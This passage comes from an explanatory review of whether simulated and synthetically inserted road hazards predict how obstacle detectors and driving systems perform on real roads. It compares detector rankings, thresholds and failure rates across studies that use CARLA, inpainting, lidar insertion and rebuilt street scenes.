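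The real videos begin 20 metres from the object, so they can't confirm the drop to 1.7% in the most distant simulated range. That is the range that matters most on fast roads, because a car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop.

The comparison is encouraging, but the simulated and real tests used different objects. The simulated videos show dogs, canoes and jet skis, while the real ones show umbrellas, bins and scooters. Some objects have rough counterparts. FPR95 was 0.4% for a simulated exercise ball and 0.6% for a real ball, but 18.5% for simulated folded cartons and 2.3% for real boxes. A folded carton lies flat and a box usually doesn't, so the difference between cartons and boxes may be unrelated to rendering. Rendered objects might also be easier to detect than real ones, but the distances in the simulated videos are greater, which could hide the advantage.

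The result shows that a detector trained on photographs can work on CARLA images without flagging the simulated road everywhere. The team tested only one detector, so the test can't show whether detectors would rank the same on simulated and real images.

AUPR and FPR95 don't require the tester to fix a threshold in advance, but a detector in a car needs one to decide which objects count as anomalies. Maag and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each dataset, and the best value was 0.72 for the real videos and 0.81 for the simulated ones. A team that set its threshold in CARLA would therefore have missed real objects that scored between 0.72 and 0.81, which the threshold tuned on real videos would have caught.

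### A false-alarm filter trained on the other dataset

After thresholding, a second model removes likely false alarms. It uses each flagged region's uncertainty, shape and position to estimate whether the region is a genuine object. Maag and colleagues trained this filter in two ways, on the other dataset or on all but one sequence in the same dataset, with the remaining sequence used for testing.

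| Filter trained on | Object-level F1, simulated videos | Object-level F1, real videos |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| The other dataset | 45.5 | 35.8 |

A filter trained on real videos lost only two points when tested on simulated ones, while a filter trained on simulated videos lost more than 14 points when tested on real ones. Some objects appear in several sequences of the same dataset, which may have helped the filters trained on that dataset. The team argues, however, that the measurements of each region still differ.

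Most of the loss on real videos was at close range. Within four metres, the filter trained on simulation scored 23.6%, against 49.2% for the one trained on real videos. Between 12 and 20 metres, the filter trained on simulation did slightly better. The team attributes the low tracking accuracy on the real videos to a large number of false objects, so the filter apparently let too many of them through.

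This loss comes from training on simulated data, as did the one in the roadside lidar contest, where detectors learned from undersized cars. It suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on CARLA alone to teach a system which alarms to ignore. The loss doesn't contradict the close agreement in FPR95, which the team measured before applying any filter.

### Six methods on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

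Hendrycks and colleagues tested six methods on both StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, whose anomalies are real motorcycles, bicycles and trains. The rank correlation between the two can be calculated from their results:

| Method | FPR95, StreetHazards | Rank | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 26.5 | 1 | 14.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum softmax | 33.7 | 2 | 24.5 | 3 | 1 |
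| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 3 | 25.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Background probability | 69.0 | 4 | 40.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Dropout | 79.4 | 5 | 16.6 | 2 | 9 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 6 | 74.1 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For $n$ methods with rank differences $d_i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

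The correlation is also 0.66 by AUPR, and 0.77 by AUROC. By each of the three scores, 12 of the 15 pairs of methods rank in the same order on both datasets. A researcher who used StreetHazards to choose between two of these methods would have made the right choice for BDD-Anomaly four times out of five. MaxLogit came first on both datasets by every score, so the paper's main conclusion held on real images.

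The scores themselves did not transfer. The confidence branch wrongly flagged 68% of normal pixels on StreetHazards and only 26% on BDD-Anomaly.

With only six methods, the correlation is also fragile. A random ordering of six methods would match a given ranking at least this well about 9% of the time. By FPR95, the correlation rises to 1 if dropout is left out, but falls to −0.2 if the best and worst methods are left out instead. StreetHazards identified the best and worst methods correctly but was little help in ranking the four in between.

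It has not been established why dropout jumps from fifth place to second. One dataset is simulated and the other real, but they also differ in their kinds of anomaly, backgrounds and training images. For instance, a withheld bicycle shares parts with several known classes, which might make the dropout network's predictions vary more than they do for a whale. Which method changes rank also depends on the score used. By AUPR, dropout is second on both datasets, and the confidence branch rises from last to third.

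Because each dataset has its own training images, the figures compare methods and can't show how a particular trained detector would do in both settings. The StreetHazards results came from a network trained on CARLA's towns, and the BDD-Anomaly results came from one trained on American photographs. The ranking on real images also isn't completely reliable, because Chan and colleagues found several labelling mistakes in BDD-Anomaly.

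The methods are also old. Current detectors often score whole regions or use large pretrained networks, and their ranking may be more or less sensitive to rendering than that of the older methods. A useful repeat of the comparison would need to include several current detectors, with one team scoring every method the same way on both datasets. Scores from separate papers would be unsuitable because differences in averaging could change the ranking.

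### Photographs redrawn from their labels

A stricter comparison uses pairs of real and synthetic images that show the same scene. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) made such pairs from 500 labelled Cityscapes images. They gave only the label maps to an image generator, which produced new street scenes with every car, person and building in its original place. They then ran both versions through a segmentation network trained on real Cityscapes photographs.

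For each image, the team measured how well the predicted area of a class overlapped the true area. The correlation between the real and synthetic results was 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians, so the synthetic results accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (0.7² = 0.49). Some of this agreement must come from the layout, since a small, distant car is hard to label in either version. The agreement is still useful because testers want to know which layouts are difficult.

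Equal overlap can hide different mistakes. In one version, the network might label a pedestrian's legs as road, and in the other it might label the head as vegetation. Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore also calculated how the network distributed the pixels of each true class:

$$\text{share}_{c,k}(i) = \frac{|O_{c,k}(i)|}{|Y_c(i)|}$$

$Y_c(i)$ is the set of pixels in image $i$ whose true class is $c$, and $O_{c,k}(i)$ is the subset that the network labelled $k$. Averaging the share of class $c$ pixels labelled $k$ separately over the real and the synthetic images shows whether the network confuses the same classes in both.

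The averages don't show where in the image the mistakes occur, so the team trained another model to classify the input as real or synthetic from the network's output. It succeeded, which means that the network's behaviour differed systematically between the two versions, even though mostly the same images were difficult in both.

The conditions favoured the synthetic images because the generator had been trained on Cityscapes, so it imitated the style of the photographs that the segmentation network was trained on. For other scenes, Rosenzweig and colleagues propose using the same generator to turn label maps from CARLA into images. They expect simulated and real label maps to differ less than simulated and real images do.

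This method would work for a child running into the road, because the generator has learned to produce images of people. A mattress is harder, because Cityscapes has no mattress class for the generator to learn from. The method is therefore better suited to testing familiar hazards than out-of-distribution objects.

### Partly hidden cars

A simulated test may also predict how detectors respond as one condition gets worse. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, studied cars partly hidden behind other cars. Their software starts with an overhead plan of the road, calculates where two cars would appear from the driver's position, and uses an image model to generate the surroundings. They made 1,200 scenes with nine images of each, so that one badly generated image would not determine the result.

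The error score is zero when a detector finds a car with complete confidence and one when it doesn't find the car. On the generated scenes, with the usual requirement for how well the detector's box must fit the car, Faster R-CNN had an average error of 11% and YOLOv5x6 had 32%. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, YOLOv5x6 did better, with an average precision of 54% against 47% for Faster R-CNN. A developer who chose between them by their COCO results would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the generated scenes.

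To test whether results from synthetic cars hold for real ones, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of photographs and slid one in front of another, producing 600 frames with six backgrounds. They compared detectors' results on these frames with results on synthetic cars seen from the side. The Spearman correlation, averaged over the degrees of overlap, was 0.91. It apparently measures how similarly the detectors ranked on the two sets of images at each degree of overlap.

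This correlation is higher than the one between StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, but the test was easier because it covered a familiar object from one angle and varied only the overlap. The "real" frames were also composites, and the synthetic scenes were built around separate images of cars. Any effect of inserting a car into a picture could therefore appear in both sets and raise the correlation. The team says that no existing dataset of real scenes matches its synthetic ones closely enough for a direct comparison.

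The images also came from a generative model, not from a simulator with 3D objects and calculated light. The study supports the idea that synthetic images can predict how badly overlap harms different detectors. It provides little evidence on whether a rendered sofa is as unfamiliar to a detector as a real one.

### A model car in four kinds of test

A full driving test includes what the car does after it perceives an obstacle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran such tests on two driving systems, using a small model car on indoor tracks. One system learned from real laps to turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

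The researchers tested each system in four ways: with a real car and real obstacles, entirely in simulation, with a real car that received simulated sensor data, and with a real car whose real sensor data had virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

| System and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles |
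|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The researchers left out the third kind of test, with simulated sensors, for both systems in the new room. Across all six rows, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. These totals are fairly close, but no row has failures in both columns. With the camera system on the hard course, only the simulated car failed. With the same system in the new room, and with the depth-sensor system on the hard course, only the real car failed.

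The false alarm probably came from the simulated images rather than the simulated steering, because the camera system still failed every run on the hard course in the third kind of test, which used a real car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that in the new room, the simulation's unchanging visuals hid how unfamiliar the real surroundings were.

Giving the depth-sensor system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles eliminated its failures on the real track, which means they had come from perception. The average gap between the real and simulated paths also shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. Errors in how the simulated car moved were sometimes large, with left turns about 45% too tight, but they didn't cause these failures.

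The numbers are small, and the 4 of 8 partly reflects the team's procedure of driving the real car until it had at least four successful runs. The obstacles were ordinary objects on an indoor track, and the depth sensor reached only five metres. The study is still a reason for caution about rendered hazard tests, because they rely on simulated sensor data. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the number of real failures in every row.

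### The dispute over realism

These results are relevant to a disagreement among dataset builders. Chan and colleagues reject synthetic anomalies as both unrealistic and unrepresentative of what can happen on real roads. They make these two claims in passing, without measurements, and each needs different evidence.

Whether rendered objects look real enough depends on the detector. One detector's FPR95 was nearly the same on CARLA-WildLife and the real videos, which suggests that rendering did little harm to its overall score. But a different detector ranked first when Tian and colleagues restyled their CARLA videos. The model car's camera system also failed in simulation on a course it could drive in reality.

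How representative the scenes are depends on which objects the builder chooses and where they go. StreetHazards represents road hazards poorly because it includes whales but no tyres. Fixing that would require a different object list rather than better rendering. Real datasets can be unrepresentative too. Chan and colleagues' own RoadAnomaly21, for example, contains unusually large objects.

Bogdoll and colleagues defend simulation on other grounds, arguing that it alone gives the builder full control of both the training and the test data. With real recordings, a detector may miss an object that appeared unlabeled in its training data, and the tester would wrongly count this as a failure to detect something new.

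This argument is about what a score means within the test, so it doesn't address the complaint that the score may not hold on a road. To benefit from the control, a team must also train its detector on AnoVox's simulated drives, so the result describes a network trained on CARLA data. A car maker can run a network trained on photographs on the AnoVox test scenes, but then it doesn't know whether the training data included the test objects.

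Researchers comparing how methods learn what is normal therefore have good reason to prefer AnoVox's controlled data, but a company assessing a finished detector learns more from the approach of Maag and colleagues, who ran the same detector on both rendered and real obstacles. The company would learn even more if the rendered obstacles matched the real ones.

### What 235 studies leave out

The shortage of matched tests extends well beyond hazards. In an October 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. CARLA was the most common simulator, used in 45 of them. Perception was a research target in 105, including 56 on cameras alone, but the mapping study doesn't list unfamiliar objects as a separate target.

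Many studies in this literature (132) compare simulation directly with reality. But of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap between the two, 15 include no substantive evaluation of whether they succeeded. Even a reduced gap may be too large for the purpose of the test.

The review sorts most of the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used two or more of these families, and only three used all four. Researchers need several kinds of measurement to trace an error from the image to the car's behaviour and then to the test result, but a study can report both image quality and collisions without showing that one affected the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not count how many studies traced errors through all these stages.

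Outsiders can rarely check or extend the work, because four fifths of the studies released nothing publicly and only seven released a dataset. The review may also have missed relevant papers, because it searched a single database for particular terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. For example, it could easily have missed a paper that introduces an anomaly dataset without describing it as a way of testing automated vehicles.

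Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs, with a full table of passes and failures and separate results for borderline cases. A small timing error can change the result when a car only just stops in time, but not when it has 30 metres to spare. A benchmark for rendered hazards would need paired results for each object at several distances and speeds.

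## Mixing rendered hazards with recordings of real roads

The model-car tests that best matched the real results added virtual obstacles to a real car's sensor data. Other teams similarly add artificial hazards to real recordings, some to test detectors and some to train them. Training on artificial hazards can improve a detector even when the images look wrong. A test has to meet a higher standard, because it should reveal which real objects the detector would miss.

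### Rendered debris in road photographs

Choe and colleagues made HazardNet's training images by adding 3D debris to photographs of real roads. Each photograph comes with a record of the weather and time of day, and a simulator renders one of 20 object models, such as a tyre, a mattress or a detached muffler, under similar conditions. The simulator also produces a mask of the object's outline. Software then estimates the plane of the road in the photograph and places the object on it. The finished image includes an exact bounding box around the object. The simulator randomly varies the object's colour, material and haziness so that the network can't rely on one look.

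This removes CARLA's artificial towns and traffic but brings back the mismatched light and missing shadows of pasted images.

The team trained HazardNet on three sets of images and tested each version on rendered and real debris. The table gives the mean average precision as a percentage.

| Training images | Tested on rendered debris | Tested on real debris |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 with rendered debris | 97.8 | 35.4 |
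| About 10,000 with real debris | 4.2 | 76.4 |
| Both sets | 97.1 | 80.5 |

Much of the fall from 97.8% to 35.4% comes from a change of objects rather than from the reality gap. The rendered test used the same 20 models as the training images, while the real test used other kinds of object, including bin bags, stuffed animals and branches. The network trained on real debris had an advantage in the real test because the team had staged all its real debris at a few private sites. Choe and colleagues attribute that network's 4.2% on rendered debris to the same narrow choice of sites.

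The 35.4% may also be too high, because the test images influenced the training data. After each round of training, the team looked at HazardNet's mistakes on the real test images and rendered new debris similar in size to what it had missed.

The most useful result is the rise from 76.4% to 80.5% when the team added rendered debris to real debris. The gain was eight points for objects 25 to 100 pixels high but less than one point for smaller objects, such as the distant debris that most concerned the team.

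### Household objects in laser scans

Mosco and colleagues insert objects into real lidar scans to test detectors. They cover the surface of a ModelNet object with closely spaced points, rotate and shrink it at random, and place it on a flat surface within 50 metres of the scanner. They then project the scan and the object onto a grid with one row for each laser beam and 2,048 columns for the directions around the car, and keep only the nearest point in each cell.

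This step makes the object hide the road behind it, lets a parked car in front hide the object, and keeps only the object's points that lie along the scanner's beams. If a scanner spreads 64 beams over 27 degrees, neighbouring beams are about 15 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a stool half a metre high gets about three rows of points.

A lidar also records how strongly each pulse returns. For a surface with reflectivity $\rho$ at distance $d$, the team calculates this intensity as

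$$i = \frac{\rho \cos\theta}{d^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. A surface that is side-on to the scanner or faces away from it gets a value of zero. A ceramic bathtub has a reflectivity of 0.60 and a glass box 0.20. The software then adjusts the values to the average intensity of the scan and adds a little random noise.

The background keeps all the irregularities of a real scan, which CARLA's lidar lacks. The materials are still unrealistic, because the formula describes a matt surface. Real glass lets much of a pulse through, and polished steel can reflect it away from the scanner, so a real glass box might return only a few scattered points where the inserted one returns a complete surface.

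Mosco and colleagues made two versions of their test based on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled scans from Germany. In one, about 40% of the scans contain a single object on the road. The other has up to four objects per scan, some of them on pavements or in parking areas. The table compares average precision on both versions with the results on STU's real anomalies. LIDO is the team's own detector.

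| Detector | STU, real objects | One inserted object | Several inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| MaxLogit | 2.0 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| RbA | 1.6 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

With one inserted object, the detectors rank in the same order as on real objects. With several objects inserted into the same background scans, LIDO falls from first to last. By FPR95, however, the order is the same in both versions, with the ensemble first and LIDO second. On the scans with several objects, MaxLogit has the highest average precision but an FPR95 of 99%, so it ranks some anomalous points very high and others below nearly everything else. A real background doesn't make a test's ranking robust when the ranking depends this much on the number of objects, their positions and the choice of score.

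The comparison with STU is also indirect. STU's scanner has 128 beams and recorded different roads, so the figures don't show how an inserted chair compares with a real chair in front of the same scanner.

### Virtual obstacles in front of a moving car

A recording can't show whether the car would have stopped, so *Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) inserts the obstacle while a real car is driving. A computer in the car draws the obstacle into each camera image before passing it to the driving software. Precise satellite positioning keeps the obstacle at one spot on the track, and the system works out the direction of the sunlight from the time, place and weather. The obstacle casts a shadow, and depth measurements from a stereo camera show which real objects should hide it.

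The car really steers and brakes, so the test doesn't depend on a model of tyres and road. But it still requires a closed track, a safety driver and a lookout, which full simulation avoids. The system alters only the camera data, so a car that also relied on lidar would get conflicting information from its sensors.

To measure the reality gap, the team placed real objects on the track and then replaced them with their 3D scans. The car started from the same position and had the same planned path both times.

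| Stage | Difference between real and virtual obstacle |
|---|---|
| Image | 4.9% of pixels differed by more than a tenth of the brightness range |
| Perception | The detected outlines had an overlap of 0.839, where 1 is perfect |
| Braking | The brake commands differed by 0.18 on average |
| Path | The end points were 1.09 metres apart on average |

One of the two driving systems, which has separate modules for detection and planning, stopped without a collision in both settings. Shen and colleagues call the 1.09-metre gap between the settings small, but this system's target speed is only two metres per second, so the gap is about half a second of driving. If the cause is a difference in timing, the same delay would come to nearly 14 metres at 90 km/h. The team also doesn't report how much two runs with the same real object differ, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation. Clouds and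 sunlight changed while people were setting up the objects.

With the modular system, drawing the obstacle took up 98 of the 455 milliseconds between the camera image and the command to the car. This delay makes the driving software look somewhat slower than it is, which is a safer error than making it look faster.

The test also included a human driver as a check on its difficulty. In the hardest scenario, virtual pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstruction, and the modular system hit them in 96% of runs. A second system, which had learned to brake by imitating people, hit them in 58%. The human driver, who watched the same altered video on a screen, hit them in only 8%. The scenario was therefore difficult but not impossible, and the images were clear enough for a person to react to.

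### Hazards from an image generator

Inpainting needs no 3D model. The user marks a region of an image and types a word such as "penguin", and a generative model such as Stable Diffusion fills the region, adapting the object's colour and light to the scene. The object has no defined size in metres and comes without a mask. Sometimes the requested object doesn't appear.

Ilyas and colleagues used inpainting to create training images for detectors. In real street photographs from nuImages, they either replaced known objects, such as cars, or added objects inside boxes marked on empty road. This produced 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial objects. They then ran Grounding DINO, a model that searches an image for whatever a text describes, on each altered region. If it found the requested object, they tightened the box around it. If it found the original kind of object, they restored the original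 photograph, and if it found nothing, they deleted the box. The generator produced another car in 1,307 of the 9,952 cases where it was supposed to replace a car with something else.

Tightening the boxes raised a trained detector's average precision from 1.3% to 46.9% on RoadObstacle21 and from 1.9% to 29.3% on Lost and Found.

Adding artificial objects to the training data also greatly improved results on the real benchmarks. A detector trained without them scored 12.0% on RoadObstacle21. Training with a quarter of them raised this to 46.4%, and using the full set raised it to 48.7%. Precision on ordinary road users fell by about two points. The best of the team's detectors reached 57.6%, compared with 48.5% for Grounding DINO used directly with text prompts. However, artificial objects stayed in the training data only if Grounding DINO could recognise them, so this check probably removed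 the most unfamiliar shapes.

*ClimaOoD* also has artificial backgrounds. Stable Diffusion generates a new street from a map of class labels and a description of the weather and place, so only the layout can come from a real road. A second network proposes boxes in the drivable area, a generator fills each with one of 93 kinds of object, and another model outlines each object to make the mask. The 10,230 training images cover six types of place, including tunnels and petrol stations, and six conditions, including fog, snow and night.

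The team trained four existing detectors on these images and tested them on four benchmarks of real photographs. AUPR rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. The average gain was largest on the Fishyscapes selection from Lost and Found (4.7 points) and smallest on RoadAnomaly21 (1.4). In a separate comparison with training sets of equal size, images of clear city streets alone produced less than half of the gain on RoadAnomaly21, and the other places and weather produced the rest. Several of the gains are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

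*ClimaOoD* also has 1,200 test images, which people selected from the generated ones. A company choosing among the four detectors tested could pick a different one using these images than using RoadObstacle21. RbA had the highest AUPR on RoadObstacle21 (98%) and the lowest on *ClimaOoD* (49%, averaged over places and weather), while UNO had the lowest on RoadObstacle21 (80%) and the highest on *ClimaOoD* (79%). RoadObstacle21's objects are smaller, which may explain part of the reversal.

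The generated weather also seems to have little effect. Bad weather or darkness lowered the AUPR by at most two points in every type of place. Real fog hides distant objects, so the generator may have drawn the hazards more clearly than they would appear in real weather.

### Size, position and label

A 3D model has a shape and dimensions that anyone can check, whereas an inpainted object exists only as pixels. The methods therefore differ in how they control what appears in the image:

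| Method | Size | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | From the 3D model | On the estimated road plane | From the simulator |
| Mosco and colleagues | Resized model | On surfaces that people had labelled as flat ground | Recorded at insertion |
| Ilyas and colleagues | No check of physical size | On labelled road, or in place of a known object | Grounding DINO, with a sample reviewed by people |
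| *ClimaOoD* | Rule based on position in the image | In the drivable area of the label map | Segmentation model, with test images screened by people |

Ilyas and colleagues place boxes of fixed sizes at random positions on empty road. If the generator fills two equal boxes with deer, one 10 metres away and the other 50, the distant deer is in effect five times as tall as the near one. Grounding DINO would accept both because both look like deer.

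*ClimaOoD* has a rule intended to make nearer objects larger. With image height $H$ and vertical position $y$, it sets the height of a box to

$$h = \frac{H}{y}$$

On a flat road, an object's height in pixels should instead grow in proportion to how far its base is below the horizon. The formula also doesn't account for the kind of object, so a dog and a sofa in the same place would get boxes of the same height. Removing the rule made the generated images less like real ones by every measure the team used, so even a rough rule seems to help.

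Wrong sizes may do little harm in training, since the detectors that Ilyas and colleagues trained improved greatly on real photographs despite the fixed boxes. They matter more in a test because they change how far away a detector appears to find a hazard. Testers could catch many of these mistakes with the calculation for the two cows if the object touched the ground and they knew the camera's height.

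### Streets rebuilt from recordings

Another method turns the recording into a 3D scene. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) do this in *NeuroNCAP* with a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene's shape and colours from recorded images and can then render it from new positions. They built scenes from 14 nuScenes drives of about 20 seconds each. Because the network represents each vehicle separately, they could take a car from the next lane and place it, stationary, in front of the test vehicle.

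They tested UniAD and VAD on the scenes. Both networks use camera images to detect objects and plan a path. On the original drives, replacing real images with rendered ones barely changed UniAD's detection score, from 0.490 to 0.489, but lowered VAD's from 0.449 to 0.413. These scores cover only objects within 30 metres, VAD's range, and exclude pedestrians.

Because the altered scenes have no real counterpart, Ljungbergh and colleagues checked how often the networks detected the repositioned car. At 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected the stationary car 97% of the time and VAD 100%, although detections within two metres of the car's true position counted.

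UniAD still hit the stationary car in 88% of runs when the team switched off a final step that adjusts the path to avoid collisions. When the test vehicle instead followed a simple rule of braking for anything UniAD detected ahead, the collision rate was 10%. The fault was therefore in UniAD's planning, and no set of labelled images could have revealed it.

A rebuilt scene looks much less artificial than a CARLA scene but is also much less flexible. The renderer can't handle rain or moving pedestrians, and objects show faults when the camera gets very close. The hazards are vehicles from the recordings, so the method is better suited to familiar dangers than to OOD objects. An object such as a mattress would need its own recording or a separate 3D model.

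Driving companies are also developing generative world models, which produce video directly instead of rebuilding one recorded street. The British company Wayve trained an early example, GAIA-1 (2023), on a large collection of real driving. In principle, a developer could use such a model to generate a rare hazard without an asset or a recording of it. But like an inpainted image, the video would come without the object's true size, distance or outline. Even if the video looked realistic, that alone would not show that a detector fails on the same hazards in the video as on a real road.

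### Repainted simulations and copied routes

*CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) keeps the simulated scene and changes its appearance. The tool repaints CARLA's images in the style of Cityscapes, KITTI or Mapillary Vistas, another collection of street photographs, at 13 frames a second while the simulator runs. Like the system Tian and colleagues used, it uses the engine's data on shape and material as well as the finished image. Pasios and Nikolaidis trained segmentation networks on the repainted images and found that repainting reduced the difference between simulated and real images.

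The paper separates the appearance gap, a difference in how things look, from the content gap, a difference in what the scene contains and where. Repainting addresses only the appearance gap. It could make the rubber of a three-metre-wide tyre look more realistic, but the tyre would still be the wrong size.

Repainting can also make the labels wrong. Pasios and Nikolaidis describe earlier systems that painted trees into the sky while the mask still labeled those pixels as sky. In another team's comparison, the method behind *CARLA2Real* removed palm trees from video game images that it was restyling to look like the German streets in Cityscapes. Palm trees are rare there, and repainting could also remove any other rendered hazard that is missing from the photographs. If it turned a sheep into pavement, the mask would still label those pixels as sheep, and a detector that correctly found nothing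 would be penalized.

Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DrivIng*, narrow the content gap by copying a real route into CARLA. They drove about 18 kilometres of city streets, suburbs and highway in Germany by day, at dusk and at night, and labelled about 63,000 moments. The digital copy has more than 1,200 hand-made buildings and 10,000 traffic signs in their true positions. For each moment, software can place simulated vehicles where the real ones were, choosing the model closest in type and size. Their published detector tests use only the real recordings, so they don't measure the gap between the real and simulated versions.

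The copy can replay traffic in two ways, and an added hazard causes problems in both. In exact replay, every vehicle keeps to its recorded path, so a car would drive through a mattress in its lane. In interactive replay, CARLA's driving software follows the recorded path but reacts to other traffic. If it steered around the mattress, the simulated scene would soon stop matching the recording.

Single frames avoid the problem. A tester could insert the same rendered mattress into a real photograph and into the matching image from the digital copy, at the same size and position. If a detector found the mattress in only one of them, the background would be the likely cause. The tester could then replace the rendered mattress with a real one at the same spot to measure the effect of rendering the object.
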